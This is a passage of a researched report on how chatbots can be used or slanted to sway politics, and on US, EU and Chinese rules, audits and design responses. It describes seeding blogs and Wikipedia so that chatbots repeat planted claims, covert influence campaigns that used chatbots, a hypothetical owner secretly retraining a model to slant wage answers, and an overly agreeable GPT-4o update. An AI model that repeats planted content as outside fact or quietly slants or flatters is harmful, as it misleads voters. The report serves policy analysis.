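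Lloyd's experience is a single before-and-after comparison, and chatbots' answers to the same question vary even when nothing online has changed. Nobody measured whether the new answer won him a vote. Two tests give firmer evidence that new online material can quickly appear in chatbots' answers. Caucus AI found that material added to Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. Digital Trends reports that a BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a blog post that declared himself the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating parts of it, but Claude was not.

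The hot-dog claim had no competition because nobody else had written about the subject, but a false claim about a senator would have to outrank thousands of other pages. The method should therefore work best for obscure candidates and local measures, about which voters also have the fewest other sources. Lloyd was entitled to describe himself on his own website, but a voter who reads his description in a chatbot's answer may mistake it for an outside assessment.

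Governments have a similar incentive to write for models' training data. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a commentary on the study by Waight and colleagues, calls that incentive "obvious", although the study did not find that governments had acted on it.

### Speechwriters, rivals and scarce attention

Sceptics can reply that none of this is new, since leaders have always had speechwriters and lobbies have long hired experts and organised letters. Some recent deceptions barely needed AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the experts' profiles were copies of work published elsewhere.

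AI makes some of this work much cheaper and faster. If a person needs ten minutes to write a distinct 150-word letter, 20,000 letters take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. A model could write them for about $40, assuming 200 tokens per letter and a price of $10 per million tokens. The saving comes from making the letters look as though different people wrote them, since identical letters were always cheap.

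Powerful actors who use a model to write their arguments also need fewer people who might object. A speechwriter can argue, resign or talk to a journalist. Models sometimes refuse requests. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But the same person also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different companies' models for different parts of their work. However, using a commercial chatbot gives its developer evidence that the developer would not have if the work were done in a private office. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, told KJZZ that the Russian operators' use of AI as a shortcut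 had helped to get them caught.

Rivals have the same tools, and weaker candidates may gain the most from them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican district of West Virginia, uses AI agents to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". But access to the same model doesn't give rivals a ministry's authority or a database of half a million contacts. It also doesn't solve the problem of generated letters in public consultations. If both sides had sent the air regulator 20,000 generated letters, its board would have learned nothing from the totals and would have struggled to find the letters residents had written themselves.

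The sceptics' best argument is that attention is scarce. Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting for Democrats, told CBS that it had sent more than 3 million messages and started about 35,000 conversations, roughly one for every 86 texts. In June 2026 OpenAI exposed Chinese accounts that were trying to stir up opposition to American data centres, and PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* described the result as "basically nothing". DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. These cases therefore give little support to the assumption in Kunievsky's model that persuasion is cheap.

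This argument applies well to floods of social media posts, which need a large audience. It applies less well to the grant rationales and the letters to the air regulator, which had to satisfy only a few officials, and to pages written for chatbots, whose readers have already asked a question.

### Cases that nobody records

Public cases are a poor guide to how common these practices are. Anthropic describes the examples in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Each developer can monitor only the use of its own models, and none can monitor an open model running on someone else's computer. HeadTopics' *OpenAI and Anthropic build election war rooms to fight AI disinformation* reports that, shortly before the 2026 US midterms, OpenAI had not disclosed any specific operation aimed at them. There may have been none, or OpenAI may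 have missed them or not been ready to publish.

Careless users are also easier to catch. The MAHA report attracted attention because its references were false, and some still contained a software tag. A ministry that asked for one-sided arguments, checked every reference and deleted the critical memo would have broken no obvious rule and left nothing for reporters to find. Many generated speeches and letters have probably persuaded nobody, and their senders have little reason to say so. We therefore cannot tell from the known cases how often generated arguments succeed.

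## Laws, public input and user choice

Suppose the owner of a popular chatbot opposes a higher minimum wage and has the developer retrain the model so that its answers on the subject open with job losses. The answers remain factually correct, and the company doesn't announce the change. Governments have tried to control such choices through purchasing and regulation. Some companies have asked the public to help write their rules, and researchers have proposed letting users choose a perspective or letting outsiders audit the models. These approaches differ in who decides how the chatbot discusses wages and in whether anyone would find out about the retraining.

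### The US government as a customer

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
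- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The exception is wide. A civil servant can ask for the conservative case against a wage rise and get it. A developer can also build in a slant if users can easily discover it, and vendors can meet that condition by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. The second principle therefore restricts hidden slant more than open slant. A slant based on a chatbot's memory of the user, like the one in the Princeton audit, fits the exception poorly because the user didn't ask for it and can't see it.

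The White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores. For some uses, such as chatbots that serve the public, agencies can also request system prompts, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests. OMB's example of a bias test uses paired political prompts, the method Anthropic uses. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

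#### What happened to the rules in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, spent 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government*. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* quotes another provision that barred a model from refusing a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Under that provision, an agency might have demanded the targeted political persuasion that OpenAI's rules forbid, as long as it was lawful.

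Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of a June draft of the GSA's AI clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version, which took effect on 19 October, is much weaker. It replaces the ban on ideological judgments with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the government may still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time.

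The Pentagon published its own contract templates on 20 October. Its departments can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the order itself is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an answer may have broken the principles (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

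One provision of the GSA clause might expose the owner's retraining in the minimum wage example. Contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in a model's output. They must also give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, as The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. But the contractor may be a reseller that knows nothing about the retraining, and a developer that considers job losses the most important fact about wages would not report the change as bias. Even if the government were notified, it might like the new answers, and the contracting officer who received the notice would have no duty under this provision to tell the public.

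#### Specification or pressure

Supporters of the order can argue that the government, like any customer, sets specifications for what it buys, and that the order leaves the private market alone. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against ideologies that make AI less accurate. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Independent audits are better evidence for the complaint than these anecdotes, because they show that several mainstream models lean left when researchers force them to choose. An agency that used such a model to summarise public comments on a wage rule could introduce the same slant into its own work.

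Critics object that a neutrality test lets officials decide which ideas are ideological. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. A model that accurately summarised research on racial discrimination in hiring might therefore satisfy the first principle but appear to break the second. Trump added to the worry at the signing by saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

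Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that officials could call content "ideological" as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor" but considers the final clause less open to political abuse than the drafts.

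Federal pressure could also affect ordinary users, since a developer that sells one model to everyone would have to change it for everyone. There is little evidence of this so far. Brookings found that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had not become meaningfully more conservative in response to politics in Washington, but it tested them in 2025, before agencies began writing the principles into contracts.

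Enforcement has also been uneven, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). A coalition that included Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok broke the order, citing its "white genocide" claims and its scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. Favouritism could explain this, but so could OMB's rule that agencies must change existing contracts only where practicable, since xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025.

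That contract priced Grok at 42 cents per agency, so withholding payment would be no threat to xAI. GSA's final clause caps a vendor's liability for the cost of removing a failed model at 25% of the order, which would be at most about 10 cents per agency if the cap applied to a contract like xAI's. The main penalty would be losing access to government customers.

Hickok also objects that vendors run their own bias tests and that users' complaints usually go to the vendor. In the minimum wage example, the company that slanted the model would receive the complaints about the slant.

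#### The Anthropic dispute

The government can also put strong pressure on developers as a customer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence work. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because the company had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

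In August, a California court had reached a different conclusion about a parallel designation under another statute. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the administration opposed that request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

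The dispute concerns military uses rather than political slant. But according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Washington court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training restrictions into it, whatever the company's motive. A government that disliked a model's political answers might try a similar argument, although it would also have to show a risk to national security.

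### European and Chinese regulation

The US order binds only companies that sell to the federal government. The European Union and China regulate chatbots that the public uses.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative systems (in force since February 2025) | Companies that supply AI systems in the EU, and organisations that use them there | No subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |
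| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Developers that have signed it and whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic" risks | Assess and limit the risk of harmful manipulation, and report to the EU's AI Office |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (in force since August 2023) | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Uphold "core socialist values", and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity |

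The AI Act's ban would be hard to apply to the minimum wage example. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique, that this appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that significant harm was likely to follow. Accurate answers that open with job losses might meet none of these conditions. The ban would be easier to apply to a chatbot designed to trick supporters of one party into missing the election.

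The code of practice covers the risk that a model's capabilities could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of these models to assess systemic risks whether or not they sign. A thorough assessment could detect that a model has become much more persuasive for both sides, which the companies' bias tests miss. It would be less likely to detect that a model had started to favour one side without becoming more persuasive.

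China's rules come closest to dictating political answers. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample must be acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Because the second set includes questions about China's political system, a developer can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

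These tests could prevent a private owner from quietly moving a chatbot away from the government's position. None of the American or European rules is designed to do that. However, the tests work by making the state the judge of acceptable answers, so they would not stop an owner from making the chatbot more favourable to the government.

### Asking the public

Companies could instead let the public write some of the rules. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants used Polis to propose rules and vote on one another's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with support across opinion groups, and rewrote them as principles for training.

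About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The researchers trained one model on each set. The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and disability. The models showed similar political leanings on survey questions.

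The selection rule limits what such a process can settle, because it removed proposals that divided the groups, such as one to put individual liberty above collective welfare. The people consulted could agree that a chatbot should be impartial, but a developer could not tell from their principles whether an impartial answer about the minimum wage should begin with poverty or with jobs.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts and explain their choices. The company compared these rankings with what its Model Spec implied and found broad agreement. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes and made the final decisions itself, adopting some and rejecting others. It rejected a proposal to give the model more freedom to produce tailored political content, which it considered too risky because campaigns could use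 it to target individuals on a large scale. The project changed the written rules but, unlike Anthropic's experiment, did not compare a model trained on the public's answers with one trained on the company's.

Consultation gives critics a published rule to cite. If the owner in the minimum wage example had published a rule on impartiality that 1,000 people helped write, the owner would break a public promise by releasing a slanted model. But somebody would first have to notice the slant, and neither project gave participants the power to inspect later models or block a change.

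### Letting users pick a perspective

Andrew Hall, the Stanford researcher who had readers rate chatbots' answers in a study, would give users more choice. In Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he argues that a chatbot should ask people which political perspective they want instead of guessing from their history. Someone who asks whether to restrict gender-affirming care for minors could request an analysis based on LGBTQ+ rights or on conservative social values, and would know which way the answer was slanted.

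Hall's case rests partly on the danger of guessing what users want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it had made the model excessively agreeable, and said it would rely less on inferences about users' wishes. People who ask political questions may be undecided, angry or just testing the chatbot, so a model that guesses what they want will tend to agree with them increasingly.

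Hall built a simple web app that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of perspectives, including libertarian and MAGA. He also sketches three designs for commercial chatbots:

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The chatbot answers normally, then offers a named perspective | Few people may accept the offer |
| Side by side | It shows answers from different perspectives together | Users may find it tiresome, and someone must choose the perspectives |
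| Marketplace | Users pick a perspective before they start | They may forget the setting or end up in an echo chamber |

The marketplace carries the greatest risk of partisan sorting. If supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage each chose a sympathetic perspective once and kept it, they might rarely read a good argument against their own view. Hall cites research showing that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these leave them less informed. But in his own survey, partisans liked neutral answers even more than answers slanted their way. Showing the neutral answer first would suit that preference. It is still unknown whether open choice would produce less sorting than quiet personalisation, and Hall lists this among the questions that companies should study. He discloses consulting income from Meta, which makes chatbots, and from the investment firm a16z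 crypto.

Some people already choose chatbots with a political leaning. Arya, from the conservative social media company Gab, gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings tests. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. When the researchers repeated the questions, it changed its answer to 42.5% of them. Users can easily learn which way Arya leans, but its answers can still be unreliable.

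A menu would not stop the owner in the minimum wage example from slanting the default answer or giving the pro-union perspective weak arguments. One of Hall's suggestions, having groups write or approve the perspectives that represent them, would help with the weak arguments. Unions and employers' groups would each have a reason to check their own perspective and complain when it changed, but no group would have the same reason to check the default answer. Competition between chatbots would protect against a slanted default only if users noticed the slant, and most people who used the biased writing assistant thought its suggestions were balanced.

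### Published prompts and outside audits

When developers publish system prompts, outsiders can see some changes within hours, as they did with Grok. Publishing them would reveal nothing in the minimum wage example, because the owner retrained the model without changing the prompt. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

An audit could detect retraining because it examines the answers themselves. The Princeton audit examined answers in people's own ChatGPT accounts, but only for a few days before one election. To catch an unannounced change, auditors would need to repeat the same questions regularly and keep some of them secret so that a developer couldn't train its model to pass. Even then, an audit could show that answers about the minimum wage had changed, but auditors would need access to training records or a witness inside the company to establish that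 the owner had ordered the change.

It is unclear who would run such audits. Brookings calls for a shared standard that third parties can use to measure political bias. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, suggests that a politically independent public agency oversee audits of voting advice and of the company policies behind it. Until such an agency exists, governments or companies could give universities and civil society groups money and access to data. Governments could also require companies to hire outside auditors, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large online platforms. This would be quicker to set up, but an auditor that depends on the company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

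Publicity might deter an owner even if most voters never read an audit. Erikson points to the Dutch data protection authority, whose warning against chatbot voting advice received wide press coverage. The authority later repeated its test for the municipal elections of March 2026 and found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about the local parties. An auditor would need repeated tests of this kind to spot a deliberate change.

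### Rules for voting advice

Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice in March 2026. Erikson thinks this goes too far, because a chatbot can explain an election to people who find party manifestos or conventional voting guides hard to use. Those guides mostly attract educated voters who already follow politics.

Erikson would extend the rules on political advertising instead. OpenAI is testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and many countries already require political advertisements to name whoever authorised them. Laws could also require chatbots to disclose how an advertisement was targeted. The EU has such a rule for online platforms, and the largest platforms responded by refusing political advertising there. Disclosure would expose a restaurant association that paid for favourable answers about wages, but not an owner who slanted the model to fit their own beliefs,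 because there would be no payment to disclose.

A ban on voting advice has a similar gap, because a chatbot that can't recommend a candidate can still describe the candidates' policies with a slant. The ban may also make slant harder to find, since researchers can count recommendations much more easily than differences in emphasis. The owner in the minimum wage example could comply with Brazil's ban without changing any answers, because people who ask what a wage rise would do are not asking how to vote.
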